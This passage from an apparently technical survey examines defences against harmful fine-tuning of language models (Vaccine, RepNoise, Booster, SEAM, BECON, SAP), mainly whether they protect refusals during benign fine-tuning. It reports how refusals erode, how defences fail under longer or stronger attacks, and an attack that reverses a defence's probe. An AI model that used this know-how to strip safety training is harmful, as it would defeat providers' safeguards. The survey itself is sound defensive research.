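Weak noise left the harmful score about the same as ordinary alignment did, and moderate noise lowered accuracy without improving safety. The strongest noise gave a very low harmful score, but accuracy was 46.6%, worse than guessing between two labels, so the model had probably stopped giving useful answers of any kind.

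The high dimension of the embeddings helps to explain the difference. An embedding in Llama2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so a random perturbation typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any one direction, and most of it misses the directions on which refusals depend. This is indirect evidence that perturbations computed from benign data would also do little to protect refusals, unless benign and harmful data happened to share sensitive directions.

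Raising ρ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 54.4% to 44.2% and accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%. But raising it from 0.01 to 1 left the harmful score at 54.4%, even though the loss on the refusal examples after fine-tuning fell from 0.0437 to 0.0075. The model had kept the refusals it was trained on but became no safer on new requests. This is a problem for the drift explanation, because Huang and colleagues measured drift on those same training examples.

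*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* reports a similar split. With Booster's term also in the update, raising ρ from 0.5 to 4 lowered the average moderation score of the answers from 0.340 to 0.221, but the refusal rate was 40% at both values and showed no trend between them. The result is only suggestive because the experiment used ten prompts, one run per setting and entirely harmful fine-tuning data.

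Chance may account for part of Vaccine's measured benefit. With 500 test prompts, the 6.2-point gap on clean data is about two standard errors, not counting variation between training runs, which another experiment suggests could be large. To save time, Huang and colleagues applied the perturbation only at intervals. Applying it every hundredth step added only 2% to the training time and gave a harmful score of 51.0%, close to the 50.4% of full Vaccine and well below the 59.2% of ordinary alignment. Applying it every ten-thousandth step still gave 53.2%. Alignment lasts about 20,000 steps under their stated settings, so that model received only about two perturbed updates. Two updates seem unlikely to lower the score by six points, so a difference of that size may be partly due to chance.

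### How T-Vaccine chooses layers

Liu and colleagues found that perturbing every layer can be counterproductive. With 10% harmful data in SST2, perturbing all 32 layers of Llama2-7B gave a harmful score of 23.75%, while perturbing only about the first 20 gave 14.60%. They used harmful examples to look for the useful layers without testing every combination.

With h for the loss on harmful examples, T-Vaccine gives layer l a score s_l and converts the scores into probabilities:

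s_l = ‖∇h with respect to layer l's embedding‖

p_l = s_l / (s₁ + … + s_L)

T-Vaccine gives each layer a sampling probability proportional to its score, so four layers with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. It recalculates the scores every 200 steps, using batches from a set of 200 harmful examples. At each step it draws eight layers according to these probabilities, then perturbs and trains only those while the rest stay frozen. This reduces memory use from 34.3 GB to 23.5 GB, which fits on a consumer graphics card.

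The perturbation itself still comes from refusal examples, as in Vaccine, so the two surveys that disagree about T-Vaccine's data are each partly right.

Without harmful examples, T-Vaccine cannot compute the scores it uses to choose layers. A provider could instead pick a fixed set or give all 32 layers the same chance, which would train each one on a quarter of the steps. Uniform sampling would train the last ten layers more often, although harmful gradients are small there and perturbation seemed to do more harm than good. Each update would still make refusals more robust, so T-Vaccine would lose only the part of its signal that guides the choice of layers.

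That method may add little. T-Vaccine's harmful score in the same setting was 14.97%, about the same as the 14.60% from perturbing the first 20 or so layers, which requires no harmful gradient. The comparison slightly favours the simple rule, because Liu and colleagues chose 20 by testing models against harmful fine-tuning, and another model might need a different number. But adding harmful examples didn't improve T-Vaccine, whose harmful score was 13.97% with 100 examples and 16.37% with 600.

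These results are also noisy. When ρ increased from 4 to 5, T-Vaccine's harmful score fell from 19.76% to 10.56%, then rose to 16.57% at ρ = 6, with no obvious reason for the dip. To measure what the harmful scores contribute, researchers would need to compare score-based sampling with uniform sampling of the same number of layers over several runs.

T-Vaccine uses harmful gradients to choose which layers to train, and these might be the wrong layers for benign data. It seldom trains the last ten layers because harmful examples produce small gradients there. But Guo and colleagues traced the loss of refusals after benign fine-tuning to the last layers. If they are right, T-Vaccine gives the least protection where benign data do the most damage. T-Vaccine's clean run did too little damage to test this.

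## Representation noising and simulated harmful training: RepNoise and Booster

RepNoise and Booster are alignment-stage defences that, unlike Vaccine, learn from harmful answers. Without harmful examples, both reduce to ordinary safety training. The provider has already used these examples by the time a user fine-tunes on benign data, but the resulting protection may not cover the way benign training weakens refusals. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a model defended with RepNoise was less safe than an undefended one. In Booster's tests, benign fine-tuning reduced safety too little to show whether the defence helps.

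### RepNoise's three terms

RepNoise trains on pairs, each consisting of one harmful question with a harmful answer and the same question with a safe answer. Rosati and colleagues minimise a loss with three terms:

J(w) = k(w) + α n(w) − β h(w)

Here k(w) is the loss on harmless text, n(w) measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random noise, and h(w) is the loss on harmful examples. The provider chooses the weights α and β.

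The last term has a minus sign, so the defence's training raises the harmful loss. Rosati and colleagues start from an estimate of how likely later fine-tuning is to move a model from its released weights to weights that produce harmful answers. A higher starting loss leaves that fine-tuning further to go, and they argue that it also reduces the number of paths to the harmful weights.

Raising the loss on some text can damage a model's general language ability, so the first term keeps the loss on harmless text low. In practice, RepNoise also uses the logarithm of h, so a rise from 2 to 4 counts as much as a rise from 4 to 8. This keeps the h term from dominating the others.

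The noise term addresses a weakness of only raising the loss. A model can make harmful answers unlikely by changing mainly its last layers, while the earlier layers still hold the information needed to write them, which leaves an attacker little to repair. A model's output can't contain more information about the input than the activations it is computed from, so if the activations on harmful text were pure noise, the later layers couldn't use them to produce an answer. RepNoise therefore trains the model to shrink the difference between its activations on harmful text and random Gaussian samples drawn at every layer.

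RepNoise needs both its noise term and its harmful-loss term to work well. After fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples at the highest of three learning rates, the model with the full defence scored 0.12 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.71 without the noise term and 0.74 without the harmful-loss term, about the same as the undefended model's 0.73.

RepNoise applies both harmful terms only to the answers, by masking the words that the two halves of a pair share, mainly the question. This may matter for benign data. Guo and colleagues think benign training disturbs the step from recognising a harmful question to refusing it, but RepNoise's harmful terms don't act directly on the model's activations for the question.

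### RepNoise without harmful examples

Both n(w) and h(w) are averages over harmful text. With no such text they disappear, and the loss becomes

J(w) = k(w)

This is ordinary training on harmless text. In the experiments on harmful questions, that text was the safe answers, so k(w) was the refusal loss f(w) and the remaining training is ordinary safety training.

Rosati and colleagues ran a control very close to this reduced version. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat on refusals to 10,000 harmful questions and then fine-tuned it on 10,000 harmful examples. Its harmfulness reached 0.76, compared with 0.74 for the undefended model and 0.12 for RepNoise. This suggests that on harmful data, the terms that need harmful examples provide essentially all of the protection. The benign tests did not include this control.

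A provider who lacked harmful examples couldn't substitute benign ones in RepNoise, although this is at least possible with Vaccine. If the provider did, RepNoise would turn the activations on useful text into noise and raise the loss on that text, while the first term would work against both changes.

### How far the protection goes on harmful data

The figures of 0.12 and 0.74 are a classifier's average harm rating for answers to 300 questions, not the share of answers it flagged. Both were measured in the easiest case for the defender, where RepNoise had trained on the same harmful examples that the attack used. This overlap mattered little, because harmfulness stayed between 0.08 and 0.12 when the defence used 5,000 examples and the attack used 5,000 different ones from the same collection.

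Stronger attacks did succeed, and harmfulness rose to 0.74 at ten times the lowest learning rate. The random seed also made a large difference. RepNoise withstood three epochs of an attack with one seed but failed within one epoch of the same attack with another.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, fine-tuned a RepNoise model for longer, and its share of harmful answers rose from 13% after 5 epochs to 43% after 50 and 56% after 100. They also note that the BeaverTails subsets used in the RepNoise and Booster experiments overlap, so some test questions may have appeared in training. They built separate sets for their own tests.

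These failures suggest that RepNoise delays harmful learning more than it removes harmful knowledge. In a probing experiment that supports this, Rosati and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations whether a question and answer were harmful. With the settings used for the main results, its accuracy was only 0.003 lower on the RepNoise model than on the undefended one. The classifier should have done much worse if the activations had become noise, although recognising harmful text is different from being able to write it.

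This weakens the argument that RepNoise, by removing harmful knowledge, should help on benign data. If the knowledge remains, a model that stops refusing can still use it.

### RepNoise on benign data

The table compares the results on harmful data with those from two tests that contained no harmful requests. R is the share of the damage the defence prevented, as defined earlier. The first row uses the classifier's scale from 0 to 1, and the other two use GPT-4's grades from 1 to 5.

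| Fine-tuning data | Undefended, before and after | RepNoise, before and after | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 harmful examples | 0.05 → 0.74 | 0.05 → 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Ten "absolutely obedient agent" conversations | 1.02 → 4.2 | 1.03 → 3.4 | 0.25 |
| Alpaca, 52,002 examples | 1.02 → 1.68 | 1.16 → 2.13 | −0.47 |

RepNoise prevented nine tenths of the damage from harmful data but a quarter of the damage from the obedient-agent conversations. On Alpaca, the defended model's grade rose by 0.97 points, compared with 0.66 for the undefended model.

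Rosati and colleagues nevertheless write that "RepNoise defends against both benign and identity shifting attacks", where identity shifting means the obedient-agent conversations. They acknowledge that the defended model was slightly more susceptible on Alpaca, but argue that its score of 2.13 is still far from a large increase in harmfulness. The undefended model scored lower, at 1.68, so by the same standard it needed no defence on Alpaca.

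The choice of test questions is unlikely to explain the 0.45 gap between the two final grades. Grades in a related experiment varied by about one point from answer to answer, which would give the gap a standard error of roughly 0.08 with 330 questions. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern, given how much the random seed mattered on harmful data.

The test questions also differed from the defence's training data. They came from HEX-PHI, which Qi and colleagues built, whereas RepNoise had trained on BeaverTails. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning a RepNoise model on 100 harmful examples made from HEX-PHI questions raised its harmfulness to 0.74, while fine-tuning on 100 examples from BeaverTails left it at 0.06. Adding 230 other HEX-PHI questions to the defence's training reduced the 0.74 to 0.01. RepNoise might therefore have done better on Alpaca if the test questions had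 come from BeaverTails.

Unfamiliar questions could explain why RepNoise gave no protection on Alpaca, but not why the model did worse than an undefended one. RepNoise may have slightly weakened the model's refusals before fine-tuning. On unsafe prompts, the RepNoise model refused outright 82% of the time, compared with 86% for the original, and more of its answers mixed a refusal with some compliance (14% against 5%). But these differences are small, and the RepNoise model also complied fully less often.

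Rosati and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on five harmless datasets that teach a model to turn ordinary text into structured data. The undefended model's harmfulness stayed between 0.03 and 0.06, so there was no visible damage to prevent. The RepNoise model scored 0.02 or less on four of the datasets but 0.16 on the fifth, a set of restaurant descriptions. They describe neither model as more harmful after this training, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.16.

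They then attacked the same models with 1,000 harmful examples. This attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness to 0.47 without the harmless training, and to between 0.55 and 0.75 after it. The benign data had apparently made the model easier to corrupt, even though its answers had looked just as safe. RepNoise held harmfulness to 0.08 or less on four of the five datasets and to 0.27 on the other, a collection of news reports. Harmful reference data can thus protect a benignly fine-tuned model against a later harmful attack, but that is different from preserving its refusals during the benign training. Some of the lowest scores may be misleading, because in another of these experiments RepNoise scored 0.00 when the model produced garbled text.

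The layers that RepNoise relies on may help explain the Alpaca result. When Rosati and colleagues froze layers 20 to 31 during RepNoise training, the defence worked almost as well, with a harmfulness of 0.13 after 10,000 harmful examples. Freezing the first ten layers removed the protection completely. RepNoise therefore seems to depend mainly on changes to the early and middle layers, while Guo and colleagues traced the damage from benign data to the last ones. The evidence is not entirely consistent, since freezing only the last layer raised harmfulness to 0.67.

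One of the designers' four conditions for a good defence is that the model should learn harmless tasks about as quickly and as well as an undefended model. RepNoise meets this condition, since the defended and undefended models ended with almost identical scores on all five structured-data tasks. A defence can meet it by leaving the benign gradient ∇b unchanged, but this also preserves any effect ∇b has on refusals.

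### Booster's simulated step

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate one step of harmful fine-tuning during alignment and train the model so that the step achieves little. They minimise

f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w′)], where w′ = w − α ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖

Here α is the length of the simulated step, and w′ denotes the weights after that step. The bracketed term is how much the step would reduce harmful loss for an attacker, and λ sets how heavily the objective penalises that reduction.

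A short simulated step lowers the harmful loss by approximately α‖∇h(w)‖, as Nguyen and colleagues show, so Booster penalises the steepness of the harmful loss, not its level. If the harmful gradient has length 5, α is 0.1 and λ is 5, the step lowers the harmful loss by about 0.5 and adds about 2.5 to the objective. If alignment training shortens the gradient to length 1, the drop falls to about 0.1 and the penalty to about 0.5. The benefit is larger during a real attack, because a step of plain gradient descent lowers the loss by about η‖∇h‖². The attacker's first step would therefore lower the harmful loss by only about a twenty-fifth as much as before.

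The exact gradient of this objective involves second derivatives, which are expensive to compute for a large model. Booster leaves them out and uses the update

w ← w − η [∇f(w) + λ(∇h(w) − ∇h(w′))]

Each step needs three gradients: one on refusal examples, one on harmful examples at w, and one on the same harmful examples at w′. Alignment took 1.86 hours, compared with 0.54 for ordinary safety training.

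If the provider has no harmful examples, both gradients of h disappear and the update becomes

w ← w − η∇f(w)

This is ordinary safety training on refusals, and setting λ or α to zero also reduces the method to it. With α = 0, the harmful score after fine-tuning on SST2 with 10% harmful data was 31.8%, compared with 8.3% for the standard settings. A separate run of ordinary safety training gave 33.7%. Since the two procedures should be equivalent, the difference of about two points roughly indicates how much results vary between runs.

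A handful of harmful examples can be worse than none. Huang and colleagues varied the number that Booster used in alignment:

| Harmful examples in alignment | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score after fine-tuning (%) | 65.9 | 61.0 | 54.0 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

They conclude that five examples are too few to simulate an attack accurately. An inaccurate simulation would explain a score near the 33.7% of ordinary safety training, but not the actual score of 65.9%. The score may be this high because the model memorised the five examples. The harmful gradient on those examples would then be small and the penalty low, even though the model had learned to comply.

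### What SST2 training does to the harmful loss

Huang and colleagues based Booster on an experiment with an aligned Llama2-7B. They fine-tuned one copy only on harmful examples and another only on SST2, and tracked the loss on harmful answers. Fine-tuning on harmful data sharply lowered this loss on both the training examples and unseen harmful examples, and raised the harmful score. Fine-tuning on SST2 raised the loss slightly and hardly changed the harmful score.

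Fine-tuning on SST2 did not lower the harmful loss, which it should have done if benign and harmful training shared a direction. Booster works by slowing the fall of that loss, so on SST2 it had no decrease to slow. Wu and colleagues found the opposite on Alpaca.

SST2 is a weak test of the general claim, because fine-tuning on it did almost no damage. Its one-word answers may also have raised the loss on long harmful answers by making the model favour short ones. The experiment shows that benign training doesn't always lower the harmful loss, but not what happens when benign training weakens refusals.

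The harmful loss may be the wrong quantity to watch. It rose from 1.58 to 3.92 during ordinary alignment, but only to 1.74 with Booster. If these are averages per token (a word or piece of a word), as is usual, the typical probability of each token in a harmful answer was about 18% under the Booster model and 2% under the ordinarily aligned one. The Booster model was still at least as safe in use. In a test with another model, Gemma2-9B, the harmful score before any fine-tuning was 0.7% with Booster and 1.5% with ordinary alignment.

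A model can refuse reliably while still giving harmful answers a fairly high probability once they have begun. This could be a disadvantage on benign data, because Booster makes the harmful loss flat without making harmful answers very unlikely. If benign training weakened the refusals, the flatness might not prevent those answers.

Without its harmful examples, Booster is ordinary safety training, so comparing the two on clean SST2 is a version of the deletion test described earlier. After fine-tuning on 1,000 benign SST2 examples, the harmful score was 1.3% (13 harmful answers out of 1,000) for ordinary safety training, 1.9% (19) for Booster and 1.2% (12) for RepNoise. Chance could easily produce the difference between ordinary safety training and Booster. The harmful examples added no measurable protection, but there was very little damage for them to prevent.

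The models also learned the task to different degrees. The Booster model reached 92.9% accuracy on SST2, while the model with ordinary safety training reached only 81.5%, possibly because it had learned to refuse even harmless questions. A model that refuses too much will have a low harmful score for reasons unrelated to any defence.

In an appendix, Huang and colleagues suggest a defence that would use benign data directly, but they leave it for future work. The provider would align the model so that later training on a task such as SST2 greatly increased the harmful loss, offsetting the effect of any harmful examples in the fine-tuning data.

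### SEAM: making harmful training destroy the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) came close to building such a defence in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, although with a different aim. Their method, SEAM, is meant to make a model useless to anyone who trains it on harmful data. The provider needs harmful examples, refusals to the same requests, and benign examples (the paper used 4,000 from Alpaca).

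SEAM's main term is the cosine between the harmful gradient ∇h and the benign gradient ∇b. Alignment training pushes it below zero, so the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions. A step of harmful training then raises the benign loss by about −η∇h·∇b, and the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as it learns to comply with harmful requests. A second term raises the harmful loss, so an attacker needs more steps and does more of this damage. The third term is the loss on refusals. Without harmful examples, only this term remains, and SEAM too becomes ordinary safety training.

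Under the strongest of five attacks, the defended model's harmful score was zero, but its average on four general tests fell from about 51% to 27%. Under a slightly milder attack, its answers were strings of disconnected words.

SEAM is meant not to interfere with training on benign data, and it did not noticeably reduce what the model could learn. In principle, though, it still has a protective effect during benign training. The product ∇b·∇h is the same whichever gradient the user follows, so if it is negative, a step on benign data raises the harmful loss, at least near the released weights and for data similar to Alpaca.

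Wang and colleagues measured safety after benign training in two experiments. When they fine-tuned on clean Alpaca, the SEAM model's harmfulness score rose from 3.8 to 4.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, while the undefended model's stayed at 5.0. When 20% of the data was harmful, the undefended model scored 76.6 and the SEAM model 9.5. Because the Alpaca run didn't make the undefended model more harmful, it can't show whether SEAM prevents benign training from doing so.

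In the other experiment, fine-tuning did weaken refusals. Wang and colleagues trained both models on 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of requests that sound sensitive but are harmless, paired with answers from GPT-5-mini. Before this training, both models refused every unsafe prompt in a separate test. Afterwards, the undefended model refused 90% of them and the SEAM model refused 98%. SEAM therefore prevented four fifths of the loss, the best result on benign data of any defence in this family.

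It is less clear that the harmful examples caused the improvement. SEAM also trains on thousands of refusals written by GPT-4o, and the undefended model had no such training. A model trained only on the refusals might have done just as well. OR-Bench is also an unusual benign set, because training a model to answer requests that merely sound dangerous is close to training it not to refuse.

Wang and colleagues also compared the benign and harmful gradients of several models. The two overlapped in the undefended model, which the researchers offer as a partial explanation for why benign data can weaken refusals. Booster separated them more, while RepNoise scattered the harmful gradients without separating them from the benign ones. If this held generally, Booster should do better than RepNoise on benign data.

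The comparison is weaker than it looks because it covers gradients for individual parts of the model, and the main plot leaves out the direction in which the gradients vary most. Wang and colleagues omitted that direction because benign and harmful gradients differ strongly along it in every model, including the undefended one. The overlap appears only when that direction is left out.

### BECON: an extension of Booster

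Nguyen and colleagues extended Booster in a defence called BECON. It measures the drop in harmful loss after a simulated step, as Booster does, but gives more weight to the harmful examples whose loss changes most. With equal weights, this measure would be identical to Booster's.

BECON is also meant to make the harmful loss curve sharply in some directions and hardly at all in others, which tends to slow gradient descent. Estimating this curvature exactly would take far too much computation, so BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and compares the lengths of their gradients. It trains the model to make the longest gradient longer and the shortest one shorter. All of these terms depend on harmful examples, and without them BECON is ordinary safety training.

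The theory behind BECON bounds how fast training can lower a loss, and Nguyen and colleagues apply these bounds to a model's harmful loss as it trains on harmful data. The bounds don't describe how training on a different loss, such as the loss on a maths dataset, affects refusals.

Their results on maths problems show a large effect on poisoned data and almost none on clean data:

| Harmful score after fine-tuning on GSM8K (%) | Clean data | 20% harmful data |
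|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 2.05 | 23.94 |
| Booster | 1.38 | 9.06 |
| BECON | 1.86 | 3.72 |

Each score is an average over three runs with 699 test questions. On clean data, the methods differ by fewer than five harmful answers per run. BECON is clearly better than Booster on poisoned data but slightly worse on clean data. Either the harmful examples make little difference to benign training, or this training did too little damage for a difference to appear. Harmful scores from before fine-tuning would help to decide between these explanations by showing how much damage the maths problems did.

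In separate experiments, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a BECON model on benign data to check that it could still learn, and reported its accuracy on SST2, news classification and maths. Wang and colleagues did the same for SEAM on four tasks. Neither paper gives harmful scores for those runs, although testing the fine-tuned models on a few hundred harmful questions would have been enough to measure them.

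## Safety probes during fine-tuning: SAP

Wu and colleagues' SAP (safety-aware probing) works while a model trains on the user's data, whereas RepNoise and Booster finish before the user supplies any. It uses the provider's own harmful and refusal examples so that moving towards less safe weights helps less with the user's task. Because these examples supply the safety signal, the signal remains even when the user's data is benign. Without the provider's examples, SAP is identical to plain fine-tuning.

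### Two meanings of "probe"

In most safety research, a probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and outputs a label or a score, without changing the activations. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) describes many such probes, which researchers train to detect harmful prompts.

SAP's probe is not a classifier but a set of small vectors added to the hidden embeddings in chosen layers. SAP calculates a new probe at every training step and discards it afterwards, so the finished model runs without one.

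*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) also uses classifier probes during training to make a model safer, but the added safety was lost after later fine-tuning on 400 conversations, even when all of them were benign. The probes were not used in that later fine-tuning, which is the stage where SAP operates.

### One training step

SAP starts from the contrastive safety loss introduced earlier, s(w) = f(w) − h(w) (refusal loss minus harmful loss), whose gradient ∇s points towards less safe weights. If L(w, v) is the loss on the user's data when the model has weights w and probe v, each training step has four parts:

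1. Calculate a hypothetical harmful step, d = α∇s(w), where α sets its size. The model does not take this step.
2. Set the probe to zero and define the probe objective, q(v) = L(w + d, v) − L(w, v). This is how much the harmful step would raise the user's loss.
3. Move the probe in the direction that raises q fastest, v = β∇q(0), where β sets the size of the move.
4. Update the weights with the probe in place, w ← w − η∇L(w, v), where the gradient is with respect to the weights.

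If q is negative, the harmful step would improve the model's performance on the user's task, so ordinary training may move the model in that direction. The probe changes the activations so that the harmful step improves that performance less, or reduces it.

Vaccine perturbs embeddings to make refusals robust, while SAP does so to change the direction of the weight update.

In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues used 2,000 examples of the user's task and 50 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. These pairs came from the public CircuitBreaker collection. The probe acted on layers 11 to 20, and training used LoRA matrices of rank 8 and batches of ten. The step sizes were η = 0.0001 for the weights, α = 0.00002 for the harmful step and β = 0.05 for the probe.

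### What remains without reference data

If the provider has no reference examples, s has no terms and its gradient is zero. The harmful step d is then zero too, and the probe objective becomes

q(v) = L(w, v) − L(w, v) = 0 for every v

Its gradient is zero, so the probe stays at zero and the weight update is

w ← w − η∇L(w, 0)

This is plain fine-tuning. The result holds for any user dataset and any step sizes, provided both loss calculations use the same batch and involve no randomness.

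With refusal examples but no harmful ones, part of the signal remains. For a small harmful step,

q(v) ≈ α∇L(w, v)·∇f(w) − α∇L(w, v)·∇h(w)

The first term steers training away from forgetting refusals, and the second away from learning harmful answers. Deleting the harmful examples removes only the second term.

Using only refusal examples removes half of the contrast, and could remove most of the signal early in training. A model that already refuses reliably has little to learn from more refusals, so ∇f is small. Springer and colleagues' theory assumes that the starting model fits its safe answers perfectly, which makes ∇f exactly zero. In that idealised case, SAP with only refusal examples would begin as plain fine-tuning and take effect only after refusals had weakened. Harmful answers are unlikely under a model that refuses reliably, so their gradient should be large.

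A benign user set removes neither term, because the user's data affect only L.

*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, which proposes a rival defence, describes SAP's probe differently. It says the probe is trained on harmful examples and "never activates" on benign data, leaving SAP's perturbations "directionally arbitrary". This doesn't match the algorithm, in which the probe doesn't need harmful input to activate. If the reference examples are missing, the probe is zero, not arbitrary.

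In the same work, SAP did worse than plain fine-tuning on medical data (an attack success rate of 21.5%, compared with 14%) and better on finance data (73.5%, compared with 81%). All the reported rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit a test of 200 prompts. With 200 prompts, each of these gaps would be only about two standard errors. The results may show that SAP is unreliable on benign data, but they don't show that its probe was inactive.

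### A case with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. Its embedding is w₁ + v and its output is w₂(w₁ + v). The user's one training example has a target output of 2, and the loss is half the squared error. With no probe (v = 0), the output is 1, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (−1, −1), so plain training raises both weights equally.

Suppose also that raising w₁ endangers refusals while changing w₂ does not. Let ∇f = (0.4, 0) and ∇h = (−0.6, 0), which gives ∇s = (1, 0). With α = 0.1, the harmful step raises w₁ by 0.1, and the probe objective is

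q(v) = ½(v − 0.9)² − ½(v − 1)² = 0.1v − 0.095

At v = 0 this is negative, so the harmful step would help the task. The objective rises with v at a rate of 0.1, so β = 2 gives a probe of 0.2. The gradient for the weights is now (−0.8, −0.96). The table shows the result of one step with η = 0.1 for three sets of reference data. Every row uses the full ∇s to measure the rise in s.

| Reference data | Probe | New weights | Rise in s | User's loss after the step |
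|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and refusal examples | 0.20 | (1.080, 1.096) | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Refusal examples only | 0.08 | (1.092, 1.099) | 0.092 | 0.320 |
| None | 0 | (1.100, 1.100) | 0.100 | 0.312 |

The full probe reduces the increase in the dangerous weight by 20% and the increase in the harmless weight by 4%. The model still becomes less safe, but more slowly, and it also learns the task slightly more slowly.

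A much larger probe would make the step safer but worsen performance on the user's task. With β = 20, the probe is 2 and the new weights are (0.9, 0.7). The contrastive loss falls by 0.1, but the user's loss rises from 0.5 to 0.94. SAP therefore relies on a probe small enough that training with it still improves the model once the probe is removed.

### Does a higher probe objective make the update safer?

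Wu and colleagues argue that raising q makes the next weight update safer. A step of ordinary gradient descent changes s by about −η∇L(w, v)·∇s(w), while q(v) is about α∇L(w, v)·∇s(w). Combining the two gives

s(new weights) ≈ s(w) − (η/α) q(v)

With SAP's step sizes, η/α is 5, so raising q by 0.001 should lower s after the update by 0.005. The same rule holds in the two-weight case, where η/α is 1 and the probe's 0.02 increase in q reduces the rise in s by 0.02.

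The argument holds for one small step of gradient descent, but it assumes the loss is linear near the current weights. SAP takes this one-step approach from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), which introduced SAM, compared one inner step with several when training image classifiers. One step approximated the maximum nearby loss well for most of training but less accurately near the end, when five steps found a maximum about 3% higher on one dataset.

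*Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) is more critical, calling SAM's gradient approximation inherently inaccurate because the path towards higher loss is curved. It also argues that taking more steps doesn't necessarily help. In SAP, more steps could cause a further problem because the objective doesn't limit the probe's length, whereas SAM and Vaccine search only within a fixed distance.

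The choice of optimiser may matter more. Wu and colleagues prove their result for ordinary gradient descent but train with AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. On the first step, this leaves little more than the gradient's sign. In the two-weight case, the gradients with and without the probe are (−0.8, −0.96) and (−1, −1). All four components are negative, so AdamW would make the same first update either way. Later updates could differ, but AdamW would still cancel any constant rescaling of a weight's gradient, so a probe has to do more than shrink the dangerous part of the gradient by a steady proportion.

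The stated step sizes also suggest that the probe is very small. To a first approximation, its length is αβ, or one millionth, times the rate at which ∇L·∇s changes with the embeddings. SAP's algorithm does not rescale the probe to a chosen length, as Vaccine does with its perturbation, so the probe should barely change the update unless that rate is very large.

Two experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that the probe nevertheless has a real effect. In the first, they added up q over training on Llama-2 and found that it fell substantially under plain fine-tuning but less under SAP, as intended. In the second, they reversed the probe's sign to simulate an attacker who knows about the defence. This attack raised the harmful score of a plainly fine-tuned model to about 60% within five epochs, much further than benign fine-tuning had. If the attack used the same benign data, the probe's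 direction must matter a great deal. A model first fine-tuned with SAP started below 24% and reached only 27.6% after ten epochs of the attack.

### Whether SAP needs the two directions to overlap

Wu and colleagues designed SAP around the overlap between useful and harmful training, for which they report a cosine above 0.3 in many layers. But SAP can still affect training when there is no overlap. If ∇L and ∇s are at right angles, q(0) is about zero, but its gradient with respect to the probe may not be. If that gradient is nonzero, SAP would tilt a neutral update towards safety.

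On Alpaca, plain fine-tuning raised Llama2-7B's harmful score from 30.9% to 33.1%, while fine-tuning with SAP lowered it to 22.6%. A defence that only blocked the damage from fine-tuning would have left the score near 30.9%, so SAP appears to have given a weakly aligned model some extra safety training, using the provider's 50 pairs. The low score therefore doesn't confirm that overlap caused the damage.

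Removing overlap may not be enough. When Guo and colleagues avoided the benign examples that conflict most with safety, one model's attack success rate still rose from zero to 54.2%, instead of 83.0%. SAP could do better than this selection method if it pushes each update towards safety as well as removing conflict.

SAP is also exposed to the curvature effect that Springer and colleagues describe, though less than a defence that measures the sensitive directions only once, because SAP recalculates ∇s at every step. But it accounts for only one small step at a time, and the proof that raising q helps doesn't cover the combined effect of many steps.

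The loss s is also an imperfect measure of safety. It can fall because refusals become more likely or because already unlikely harmful answers become even less likely. Only the first change directly protects refusals. A model could also improve on the 50 reference pairs without becoming much safer on new requests, although the lower harmful scores suggest that at least some of the benefit carried over.

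### Changing the reference examples

Wu and colleagues drew three different sets of 50 pairs from CircuitBreaker and repeated the Alpaca experiment with each. The harmful scores, averaged across Llama2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, were 22.97%, 23.07% and 22.93% for the three sets, so the choice of pairs within the collection made almost no difference. Tripling the number of pairs by combining the sets lowered the average slightly, to 21.53%.

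All three sets came from the same collection, so the experiment doesn't show how SAP would perform with reference examples that cover different kinds of harm. SAP's protection does transfer to some extent, since the test requests came from two other collections, AdvBench and BeaverTails.

None of these runs removed the harmful answers while keeping the refusals, as the deletion test described earlier would. Another useful control would replace the probe with a random one of the same length, as Huang and colleagues did for Vaccine. If the random probe worked just as well, the reference examples would not explain SAP's benefit.

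### Changing the probe

The table shows Llama2-7B's harmful scores, in per cent, after fine-tuning on Alpaca with the probe in different layers.

| Layers with a probe | β = 0.02 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 24.8 | 22.7 | 25.3 |
| 11 to 20 | 22.5 | 22.6 | 23.1 |
| 21 to 30 | 24.6 | 24.0 | 25.1 |
| All | 23.7 | 22.9 | 25.3 |

Wu and colleagues recommend the middle layers, where they think the model's representations of safety and of the task are most closely mixed. At the default β, the middle layers lead the early ones by only 0.1 points, which is much smaller than the standard error of about 1.3 points for each score with 1,000 test requests.

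Their tests with probes in just two layers support this explanation even less. Averaged over three larger values of β, the harmful score was 22.0% with probes in layers 5 and 7, compared with 23.5% for layers 13 and 19 and 23.3% for layers 15 and 17. Layers 23 and 29 gave the worst result, 27.6%. These results are stronger evidence for avoiding late layers than for choosing middle ones.

The weak results in late layers don't contradict Guo and colleagues, who traced the damage from benign data to the end of the model. A probe in an early layer can alter the updates to the final layers because it changes the input to every layer after it, while a probe in layer 29 changes the input to only the last few.

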